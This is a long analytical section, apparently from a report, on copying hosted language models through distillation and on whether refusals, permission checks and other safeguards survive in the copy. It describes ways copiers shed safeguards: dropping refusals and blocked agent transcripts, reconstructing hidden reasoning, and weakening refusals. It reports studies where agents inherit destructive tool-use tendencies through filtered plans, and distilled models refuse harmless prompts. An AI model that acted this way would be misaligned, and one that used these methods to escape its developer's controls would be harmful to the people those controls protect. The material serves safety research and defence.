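Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 exam questions right. One copy gives the same answer as the original on 97 questions, including all 10 that the original got wrong, so its fidelity is 97% but its accuracy is only 87%. A second copy keeps 88 of the original's right answers, corrects 6 of its mistakes, and gives wrong answers that differ from the original's on the other 6 questions. Its fidelity is 88% and its accuracy is 94%. The first copy is the better replica, although the second would do better on the exam.

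High fidelity helps an attacker who wants to test attacks on the copy, because an input that works against a close copy is more likely to work against the original. But high fidelity is hard to achieve by training. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all the original's training data and its training settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same data and settings produce somewhat different models. A copier who has only the original's answers to learn from should expect lower fidelity than that, though the copy may still be very accurate.

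A refusal is part of how the original answers, and a copier who cares only about skill has no reason to preserve it.

These definitions come from work on classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels. They fit language models less well, because two explanations of a proof can differ in every sentence and both be correct. Researchers therefore mostly measure copied skill with problems whose answers a program can check, so the evidence about reproduced copies is much better for mathematics and programming than for tasks like giving advice or planning.

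### Training a student on a teacher

Distillation aims to transfer skill from one model, the teacher, to another, the student, which learns from examples the teacher provides. The student normally starts as a base model, which has already been trained on a large body of text and can write and do some arithmetic.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, popularised a form of distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and that the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the quantity

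L = −Σ p(*v*) ln q(*v*),

where p(*v*) is the probability that the teacher gives to the token *v*, q(*v*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the student starts with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, L is about 0.60. It falls to its minimum, about 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student thus learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more tempting mistake than Melbourne.

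Small probabilities have little influence on L, so developers often flatten the teacher's distribution first. They raise each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is called the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities in the example become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, so the wrong answers have more influence on the student's training.

Someone outside the company usually sees only the word the teacher picked. In that case the copier can collect whole answers and train the student to make them as probable as possible. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the student's weights change so as to increase

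Σ ln q(yₜ | *x*, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the student would have written exactly this answer. The procedure is the same as ordinary training on human text, except that a model wrote the text. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as common practice and use it throughout their experiments.

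On average, the teacher's text gives the same training signal as its probabilities at a temperature of 1, but the text is noisier. If the teacher answers the question about Australia many times, it writes Canberra in about 90% of the answers, Sydney in 8% and Melbourne in 2%. After 100 answers, a copier's estimate of Sydney's 8% would typically be off by about 3 percentage points, whereas a single response with the probabilities attached would give the exact figure. Hiding the probabilities therefore slows a copier down, much as hiding the scores did for Tramèr and colleagues. Text also has a practical advantage, because the student and the teacher may split words into tokens differently, which makes their probabilities awkward to compare but doesn't affect written answers.

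Learning from finished answers has a weakness, because the student trains by continuing the teacher's text but in use has to continue its own, including its mistakes. A developer that has both models can correct for this by letting the student write and comparing its probabilities with the teacher's at each step, as the developers of Qwen3 and Gemma have done. A copier without access to the teacher's probabilities cannot make this comparison, but it can ask the hosted model which of several answers is better and why. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists such judgments among the things a student can learn from.

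### Measuring how much ability passes across

A student's test score after distillation means little without its score beforehand. Researchers often use a ratio called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Suppose a student model scores 40 on a mathematics test, its teacher scores 80, and distillation raises the student's score to 70. The student has gained 30 of the 40 points that separated them, so it has recovered 75% of the gap. A stronger student that went from 60 to 72 would have recovered 12 of 20 points, or 60%. By this measure the second student learned less from the teacher, but it is now the more capable model, and its final score is more relevant to concerns about misuse than the share of the gap it recovered.

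When the initial gap between teacher and student is small, even a small gain produces a large ratio. If the teacher scores 62 and the student improves from 60 to 63, the student has recovered 150% of the gap. The ratio also applies to only one task at a time. The student that recovered 75% on mathematics may have recovered only about 3% on translating contracts, improving from 50 to 51 when the teacher scores 80. A claim such as "the copy has most of the original's ability" therefore can't be checked unless it lists the tasks.

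The ratio also doesn't show that the teacher caused the gain. The first student might have reached 60 by practising on the same problems alone, in which case the teacher's answers would account for 10 of the 30 points. To separate the effect of the teacher's answers from that of practice, an experimenter has to train a second copy of the student on the same questions without the teacher.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

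In early 2023 many people thought copying ChatGPT would be cheap. Several groups had trained small models on its answers, and the results looked impressive in conversation. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

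On tests with checkable answers, however, the students closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not heavily cover. They had picked up its fluent, confident manner but not its knowledge, and the crowd workers had often missed the students' errors. More imitation data did little to fix this, while a better base model helped considerably. The paper's results still left room for imitating a particular skill with data on that skill, although many readers took the paper to mean that imitation did not work.

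*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built it, used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated with R1, to train six smaller models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. On the 2024 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8% and the smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%. A base model of that size that practised without R1's examples reached only 47.0%. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so this was not an attack, but it showed that reasoning skill could pass from one model to another through text.

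The other result suggested that a small amount of text could be enough. Researchers from Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI chose 1,000 problems from a pool of nearly 60,000 for their difficulty, variety and quality, and added reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The Decoder's *Getting the right data and telling it to 'wait'* reports that they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on these examples in 26 minutes, using 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The student, s1-32B, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some mathematics tests. Choosing problems at random or by only one of these criteria gave results up to 30% worse, while training on the whole pool brought no improvement. Some of the performance came from inserting the word "Wait" while the model was in use, which made it think for longer.

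The training text explains part of the difference between 2023 and 2025. If the answer to a competition problem is 204, a student model that sees only the answer has one number to learn from, while a student that sees a 3,000-token solution can learn from every token, including those that show how to check a step or abandon a failed approach. The base models had also improved. The Qwen2.5 model on which s1-32B was built had already learned a lot of mathematics. A thousand examples could hardly have taught it the subject, and more plausibly taught it to use what it knew.

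### Practice after imitation

Imitation is often only the first stage, and reinforcement learning can follow it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. Javaheri and colleagues note that earlier tests of defences against distillation measured the student right after imitation, as if the copier would stop there. They compared the methods on mathematics, using the same questions for each and students from several model families. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for every student but one. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both, although they could test this combination only on students with up to 3 billion parameters.

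With DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter students, by contrast, distillation worked far better than practice alone. The difference in teachers is the likeliest explanation. Javaheri and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter teacher for most of their students, while DeepSeek's teacher, R1, was vastly larger than any of its students and had much more to teach them. Published research disagrees on which method is better in general, but a copier can use both.

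Combining distillation with reinforcement learning works well because the two methods improve different things. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did more to improve how often a student solved a problem in one attempt, while distillation did more to improve how often it solved the problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a student solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and makes 16 attempts at it during reinforcement learning. The chance that any attempt succeeds is less than 2%, so there is usually no success to reinforce. If the teacher's examples raise the success rate to 1 in 10, the chance of at least one success is about 81%, and reinforcement learning can then make that success reliable. An earlier study by researchers at IN.AI, Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University fits this account. It found that students trained on long chains of reasoning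 later gained more from reinforcement learning than students trained on short ones, according to The Decoder's *AI study reveals key factors behind LLM's long-term reasoning abilities*.

A copier may therefore not need very good examples. Most providers hide the model's reasoning and show users a summary. Javaheri and colleagues compared students trained on a teacher's full reasoning with students trained on approximate reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries and answers. In a test with open-weight models, the students trained on full reasoning were ahead after imitation, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the harder problems. The result was similar when the teachers were two hosted models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The reconstructions only had to be good enough for the student to start learning by practice, even if they didn't match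 what the teacher had written.

These experiments trained small student models on mathematics problems, where a program can check every answer. It is less certain that the results hold for a large student model on long programming tasks. Javaheri and colleagues expect them to, but did not test this.

### OpenAI's comparison of two students

OpenAI has studied whether a student model trained on harmless programming and computer defense work by OpenAI's models might also become better at attacking computer systems. A runtime that refuses every request for an attack would not prevent this, since the copier would never need to ask for one.

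OpenAI started each training run from the same pretrained student model. One version learned from the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning and its interactions with tools, all of which users can normally see. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning, which OpenAI calls protected reasoning because the company tries to keep it from users. Both versions learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Because they started from the same model, differences between them should come mainly from the training material.

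OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on OpenAI's post of 20 November, gives the most detailed account of the results. After imitation, the student with the exact reasoning usually performed better. After the further training, it stayed ahead only when both students could use the largest amount of computing that OpenAI tested. With less computing, the student that had learned from ordinary visible content performed better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the tests were cybersecurity benchmarks and places the remaining advantage at "higher inference budgets".

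An inference budget is the amount of computing a model may use while answering. For a reasoning model, this largely means how much it may write. A student trained on exact reasoning may have learned to work at length, which would help with a large budget but hurt if a small one cut it off before it finished. That would explain the reversal, but it is a guess, and neither news report explains it.

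According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI thinks the results suggest that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive skill. That is a fair reading for attackers who can pay for the largest budget, as serious attackers may well be able to. The largest budget may also be the most realistic one, because breaking into a system can take hours of trial and error. But OpenAI was announcing better protection for its models' reasoning at the same time, so it had a reason to stress the cases in which that protection helps over the loss at smaller budgets, which is equally part of the result.

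Both students learned from the teacher, so the difference between them shows only what the hidden reasoning adds. Premise 4 depends more on how much offensive skill a student gains from visible content alone. Measuring that requires scores for the student before training, the student trained on visible content, and the teacher. These scores give the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the original gap between student and teacher that training closes. If that share were 70%, hiding the reasoning would protect only a fairly small remainder, while at 10% the student would still lack most of the teacher's additional skill. Neither news report gives any scores.

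Javaheri and colleagues found almost no advantage from full reasoning after reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found one only in part of the range. The two studies agree only roughly, since they differ in subject and in how they prepared the visible content. Still, their results suggest that reinforcement learning lets a student model make up for much of what the provider hides.

### What limits a reproduced copy

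The most obvious limit on a student is its base model. DeepSeek trained all its students on the same kind of examples, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, while the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%. The researchers at IN.AI, Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon also regarded model size as the main constraint, and suggested that habits such as double-checking an answer may be present in a base model before anyone trains it to reason. A student far weaker than its teacher can also pick up new faults from distillation, such as repeating the teacher's conclusions just as confidently when it cannot carry out the steps that led to them.

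This limit has been loosening, because a copier can start from an open-weight model that someone else has already trained. Suppose a company trains such a model to imitate a teacher, using 4 billion tokens of the teacher's answers, and the open-weight model was itself trained on 10 trillion tokens. The computing needed to train a given model grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the imitation would take about 1/2,500 of the computing used to train the base model. As open-weight models improve, the same set of stolen answers produces a better copy.

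The prompts also limit what the student learns. It trains only on answers to what the copier asked, so it doesn't pick up the teacher's knowledge of an obscure subject unless a prompt draws it out. The imitation models of 2023 improved where their training data was dense and hardly at all elsewhere. But related skills can improve together, which is why OpenAI tested whether defensive work teaches attack. A copier who wants one skill can concentrate the prompts on it, but copying everything the original can do requires examples of every ability, including those nobody has thought to ask for.

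According to the Frontier Model Forum, what the student can do depends partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing is available for training. Reinforcement learning needs far more computing than imitation because the student has to generate all its attempts, and running the finished copy with a large inference budget takes more computing still. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, concludes that distillation can neither reproduce a leading model's full capabilities nor remove the need for advanced computing. Distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller and cheaper systems.

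Some developers think distillation will become less useful. In a December 2026 speech carried by IT之家 (*字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”*, 2026), Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for training large models after pretraining at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, explained why the company does not rely on it. Zhu expects models to do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of words, which would make any reasoning a copier obtains harder to read and less useful. Zhu also said that adding a few trillion tokens of distilled text late in training improves a model quickly, but leaves the team unable to tell whether its own earlier work was any good.

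ByteDance admits that it is behind the leading American companies, and it has an interest in presenting its slower route as a principle. The prediction about readability is still plausible, but the experiments with summaries weaken it because students did well without the teacher's exact reasoning. If a model's reasoning contained no words, however, the provider might have nothing to summarise, and users might see only the model's answers and tool calls. A copier would then have to find out how much a student can learn from those.

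## Whether refusals are copied along with capability

A copy that refused whatever the original refuses would be less dangerous, so it matters whether distillation passes on refusals as well as skill. The student may not learn the teacher's refusals. It may also lose refusals of its own, since a copier often starts from an open-weight model that its developer has already trained to decline some requests. A good test therefore scores the teacher, the student before distillation, and the student afterwards on the same harmful requests.

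### What the training loss leaves out

Distillation trains a student model to reduce a loss summed over the teacher's collected answers, so prompts the copier never sent don't affect the loss. Suppose the copier sent only ordinary medical questions, and two students assign the same probabilities to every collected answer. Both have the same loss even if one would refuse to forge a prescription and the other would write it, so the training does not favor the one that refuses.

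The student's response to the request then depends on its earlier training and on the side effects of distillation, which can be large because the same weights handle every prompt. Suppose that before distillation the student refuses 70% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. None of the collected answers is a refusal, so training lowers the loss a little by making refusals less likely. If it cuts the odds of a refusal to a seventh on every prompt, the refusal rate on harmless requests falls from 1% to about 0.1%, a change too small to notice, while the rate on harmful requests falls from 70% to 25%. Real training may not shift all prompts equally, but the example shows how training on harmless material could weaken refusals of harmful requests.

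Someone training a copy on a model's replies could collect refusals by asking harmful questions, but has little reason to, because a refused question costs money and teaches the copy nothing about a subject such as medicine. Ordinary quality checks also remove refusals unintentionally, because a refusal is never the right answer to an exam question. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) kept only questions that every version of their teacher model had answered correctly, and their training data contained no refusals.

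The student is even less likely to learn a runtime refusal, because the original model did not write it. The copier may see only an error message or a closed account. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) points out that commercial services show the final text without the reasons for a refusal or any safety labels. A student cannot learn from that text how the filter decides.

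### Ten thousand transcripts of an agent

Suppose someone copies a hosted agent by collecting 10,000 transcripts of it doing office work, with five tool calls in each. They drop the 200 transcripts in which the permission check blocked a call, because those tasks usually failed, and train a student model on the other 9,800. These contain 49,000 tool calls, all of which went through. The student learns how to write a call, when to make one and what to do with the result, but none of its training examples shows a call being blocked.

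On the copier's machines, the student may then get a task like the 200. It will probably propose a call and wait for the result, as it learned to do from the other transcripts. If the new host has no permission check, the harness executes the call.

Keeping the 200 transcripts would hardly help. The teacher wrote the blocked call, so a student trained on these transcripts learns to propose it. The harness added the "permission denied" that follows, and a copier would normally leave such text out of the loss because the student never has to produce it. The student might learn to react sensibly to a denial, for example by asking the user what to do, but the new host would not issue one. The block would become a trained refusal only if the copier rewrote the transcripts so that the agent itself declines to make the call, and a copier would do that only if they wanted the student to refuse.

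Dropping the blocked transcripts may not stop the student from learning the teacher's tendency to propose such calls. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to prefer destructive actions such as deleting files. They had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks, then discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete" or "wipe". They trained a student on the remaining plans, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher. On tasks where deletion was one option among several, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

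Part of that rise came from the form of the plans, which were short and immediately committed to one action. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format, reached 6.9%. In a second test, the agents could look around before acting, and a program carried out their calls. The destructive teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model. Results varied a lot between training runs. The three runs behind the 35.5% figure gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Students mostly obeyed when a prompt explicitly forbade destruction.

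If a hosted model often proposes forbidden calls because its developer relies on the runtime gate to stop them, a student model trained on cleaned transcripts may acquire the same tendency and then run without the gate.

### A copied medical model

To test the loss of safety directly, Jahan and Sun sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters on 25,000 of the harmless question-and-answer pairs. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training took 16 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip and cost about $12 by their estimate.

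They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the teacher, the student and the untuned Llama model. The classifier Llama Guard labelled each response safe or unsafe, and a separate measure counted how often each model answered substantively instead of refusing.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Answered instead of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3 8B, untuned | 46% | 78% |
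| Llama-3 8B after distillation (student) | 86% | 94% |

On the same 50 prompts, the student gave 43 unsafe answers (86%) and the teacher 33 (66%). Jahan and Sun report that the labels for the two models differed on only 10 prompts, so the student must have been the unsafe one on all ten. If each model were equally likely to be the unsafe one when the labels differed, the same model would be unsafe all ten times in only about 1 in 500 tests. The gap is therefore unlikely to be noise, even though the test is small and the margin of error on each rate is about 10 to 14 percentage points.

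A second run used 5,000 prompts that a language model had written by paraphrasing a much smaller set. The student was again the least safe, at 65%, compared with 49% for the teacher and 48% for the untuned model. The student's rise over its starting point shrank from 40 points to about 18. Paraphrased prompts also provide less evidence than 5,000 separate requests would.

The refusal column is harder to accept. Meditron supposedly gave a substantive answer to only 7 of the 50 prompts, yet Llama Guard labelled 33 of its answers unsafe. At least 26 answers must therefore have been counted as both refusals and unsafe. Some may have been mixed replies, like one that confirmed a person could fake a heart attack and added that this would be unethical. But 26 is a lot of mixed replies, and the automated grading may have been wrong. The teacher is safer than the untuned model in one column and less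 safe in the other, while the student is the least safe in both.

Meditron was also a poor choice of teacher for this question, because a model that answers two-thirds of harmful requests unsafely has little safety to pass on. A student that imitated it perfectly would have gone from 46% to 66% unsafe answers by inheriting its faults. A general push towards answering is the obvious candidate to explain the rest of the rise to 86%. Consistent with that explanation, unsafe answers rose with more training data, from 76% with 5,000 pairs to 86% with 10,000, although the difference is only five prompts.

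The student may also not have been a good copy. Its answers scored 0.42 for similarity in meaning to Meditron's, lower than the untuned model's 0.50. The paper's discussion lists the student's similarity to its teacher as 0.54, but in the results that figure is the student's similarity to its own untuned version. The fidelity test compared wording and meaning, so it did not establish whether the student's medical answers were correct.

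Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training student models only on permitted outputs recovered about 40% of a hazardous-capability gap. The student models had no refusals to begin with, so the result measures capability, not the loss of refusals.

### Losing refusals that the student already had

The untuned Llama model in the medical study seldom refused, so that study doesn't show what happens to a student that already refuses well. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (September 2026), using small chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each student learned from a larger model in its own family on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half of the training signal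 came from the teacher's probabilities and half from Dolly's answers.

All three students became easier to misuse. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 12% to 40% for the Llama student, from 12% to 20% for Gemma and from 18% to 31% for Qwen. Gemma did worst on another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, where its rate rose from 16% to 51%. But on AdvBench, none of the three complied with more than 6% of requests. The students had lost some of their refusals and kept others, so results from a single benchmark could be misleading.

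Those figures come from training in chat format, in which special markers show who is speaking. When Budathoki and colleagues left the markers out of the training text, the HarmBench rates after distillation were 30%, 14% and 18%. They tested every student in chat format, so the rates may be lower because plain-text training affected the students' behaviour in conversation less. These students also improved less at following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but in their own tests a Llama student that trained in chat format with a teacher reading plain text reached only 13%.

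The teacher may not be the main cause. Training in chat format on Dolly's own answers, with no teacher involved, also raised the HarmBench rates, to 23%, 13% and 32%. Much of the drop in refusals therefore seems to come from further training on material without refusals. That would fit the explanation from the training loss, which doesn't depend on who wrote the answers.

Distillation can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so a student that refuses often is not necessarily refusing the requests its teacher would. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (June 2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained models. In a test of moral judgement, the distilled models refused 32% of harmless prompts, while the ordinary ones refused 0.5%. The distilled models leaked less private information, but they declined only 8% of questions about events after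 their training data ended, where a guess is likely to be wrong.

### Training a student on refusals

If the problem is that the collection contains no refusals, adding some might solve it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (February 2026). They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three student models on its replies. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these.

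| Student | Unsafe before training | After training on all replies | After training on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on the safer model's replies made none of the students safer overall. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training, Llama's small rise was within the noise, but the rises for Gemma and Qwen exceeded it.

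A likely reason is the content of o1-mini's replies. Another model, acting as a judge, classed about 57% of them as plain refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, in which o1-mini engaged with the subject but stayed within safe limits, for example by handling a risky role-play with care. In training, a boundary case counts as an example of answering a harmful prompt. o1-mini usually stopped where it should, but a small student model trained on some 9,000 such replies may learn to engage without learning those limits.

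Training on plain refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than at the start, although Gemma still ended up less safe. A student can therefore learn refusals from another company's model through text, if someone deliberately collects them and chooses them well. The same training lowered all three students' scores on a school mathematics test by between 4 and 9 percentage points, which gives anyone copying a model for its reasoning skill a further reason to leave refusals out.

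Other forms of caution can fail to transfer even when the teacher's text shows them. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, April 2026) studied questions about groups of people, only some of which call for recognising real differences between the groups. The researchers told the teacher, DeepSeek-Chat, to explain the right decision in a few sentences and avoid harmful content. After training on these explanations, a Llama-3 8B student made the right decision 68% of the time, up from 39%. But on 26.8% of the test questions, its explanation was more harmful than before training, most often because it no longer pointed out a harmful assumption. The same kinds of harm appeared in only 2.0% of the teacher's explanations.

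*DART*'s main finding is about explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals. Pan and colleagues also relied mainly on DeepSeek-Chat to judge harm, though human raters agreed with it reasonably well. To repair the student, they had the teacher write safer explanations for the 435 bad cases and trained the student on them, which left 119 bad cases. As the paper describes it, they trained and tested the repair on the same questions, so it is unclear how well it would work on new ones.

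A student model can also learn a teacher's reasoning about safety, but only incompletely. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained students on stronger models' reasoning about whether and why to refuse. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The students still gave some unsafe answers, in which their token probabilities were closer to those of the original student than they were in safe answers. This suggests that the unsafe answers were behavior left over from before the training. Many of these failures were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to a prompt that had first produced an unsafe one, more than half were often safe.

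Two other methods train refusals without an outside teacher. In one, *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), the student writes its own refusals. The researchers tell it that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, keep the replies that a safety classifier accepts, and train the student to give such replies without being told. This reduced a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's harmful answers on HarmBench from 53% to 29% and barely changed its reasoning scores. Methods that use a larger outside teacher can also help, but did so less reliably. STAR-1 reduced the rate to 37%, while SafeChain reduced it only to 47% and made the model worse on a second benchmark.

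*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model with just 100 harmful prompts. The teacher is the same model, with its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) changed so that it refuses everything. Training adjusts the student's probabilities only for 50 tokens typical of refusals, to avoid damaging its other abilities. The average rate of unsafe answers across seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3 8B.

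These results show that the owner of a student model can improve its refusals with few resources, but not that a hosted model's refusals transfer to a student trained for another purpose. *SafeSteer* also requires access to the teacher's activations, which a customer of a hosted model doesn't have.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The training loss explains why refusals need not transfer, but does not rule out indirect transfer. Training on one kind of text changes weights that the model also uses for other things, and sometimes this passes on one of the teacher model's traits. The best-known demonstration is *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, they told a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers sometimes showed a preference for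 cats too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appears mainly when teacher and student share a base model.

This process can affect refusals. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained student models on a teacher's answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. Teacher and student started as the same chat model. When the teacher was unmodified, the students kept their refusals, complying with 2% of harmful requests for Llama-2 and 6% for Qwen2.5, about the same as their teachers' 1% and 4%. Because the students had these refusals from the start, the result shows that refusals survived the training, not that the teacher passed them on.

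König and colleagues then weakened the teacher's refusals while it answered the same harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%, and its student with 60%, up from 6%. The student had therefore taken on about 61% of the teacher's change (54 of 88 percentage points). The Llama student took on 32% at the strongest setting, and almost nothing as long as its teacher still refused more than half of the requests. Unsafe behaviour thus passed from teacher to student through harmless text. The experiment did not test whether a cautious teacher would make an incautious student safer.

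Tang and Yen tested both directions, mostly with students from other developers. They made two versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to complete a task. Both versions answered the same ordinary science questions, and each student trained on one version's correct answers. In a test where an agent must either pursue its goal or avoid a stated risk to people, a student based on IBM's Granite model chose to avoid the harm 52% of the time after learning from the more cautious teacher and 28% of the time after learning from the other. Leaving out the roughly 2% of tokens on which the two teachers would have chosen differently reduced this gap from 23 points to under 10. With teachers built on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker and depended on the student.

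The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on whether Tang and Yen's students refused plainly harmful requests. The two teachers refused such requests about equally often, so there was hardly any difference to pass on. The experiment supports a claim about attitudes to risk, but it doesn't settle whether students pick up refusals from a teacher's ordinary answers.

Sharing a base also mattered in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, by Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) at Redwood Research. They want to use weaker students to expose bad traits that a powerful teacher hides. Distillation made students more likely to confess to such traits, but this effect largely disappeared when the student did not share the teacher's pretrained base. They also found training methods that pass on as much capability as ordinary distillation but much less of a teacher's fondness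 for an animal, which they used as a stand-in for misalignment. If the same holds for caution, a trainer could copy a model's skill without most of its caution, though they did not test this.

Hidden transfer works best when both models share a base, but someone copying a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic normally has no access to its base and has to start from a different one. The exception would be a hosted product built on an open-weight model, because the copier could start from the same weights. The size of the effect is uncertain in either case. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, and König and colleagues also used a form of LoRA, so training all of a student's weights might give a different result.

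### Which safeguards a student can acquire

The evidence comes mostly from students with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and a larger student might be better at learning where a careful teacher stops. With that reservation, the original's safeguards differ a good deal in how they could reach a reproduced copy:

| Safeguard | How a student could come to have it |
|---|---|
| The teacher's refusals in words | The copier asks for things the teacher refuses, keeps the plain refusals and trains on them |
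| Refusals already in the student's starting model | The student has them before distillation, and they survive to the extent that later training does not weaken them |
| A general leaning towards caution | It sometimes passes through ordinary answers, depending on the pair of models |
| Filters, permission checks and account limits | It cannot acquire them as working controls, though it could learn to write similar messages |

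A student that has learned to write "permission denied" has only a trained refusal. It may write those words when no rule forbids the call, or make a forbidden call without writing them, because nothing compares the call with a list of rules.

Whether a copy has the first kind of safeguard depends on what its new owner wants. A company that imitates a rival to sell a product may want refusals to protect its reputation or comply with the law. It can train them in with a method like *THINKSAFE*, and they will reflect its own policy, not the original developer's. Someone who wants a model for attacks will leave refusals out, and may also remove any that the starting model had.

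The copy's test scores do not show which of these has happened. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report both a student model's main score and what it has lost, because a student can match its teacher on that score and still lack abilities that made the teacher reliable. Someone who copies a model in secret is unlikely to publish such a report, so the original developer would have to get access to the copy and test its refusals.

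## Copying campaigns against hosted models, and the defences

American AI developers and US security agencies have accused at least eight Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of hosted American models without permission. If the accusers are right, these companies have already tested premise 4 on a large scale by trying to collect enough answers from models behind other companies' runtimes to reproduce their abilities in their own models. Nearly all the evidence comes from the accusers. There is fairly good evidence that the collecting happened, but much less evidence of how far it improved the models.

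### The accusations

Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and an answer from one of its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share could still be a useful amount, since DeepSeek trained its own student models on about 800,000 examples and s1-32B learned from only 1,000.

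The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's programming, tool use and reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can guide reinforcement learning, and rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its models to steer away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek was collecting data to teach caution as well as skill, but it chose what its models would be cautious about, independently of Anthropic's safeguards.

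In September Anthropic published much larger numbers, and named four more companies, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Not mentioned | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
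| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
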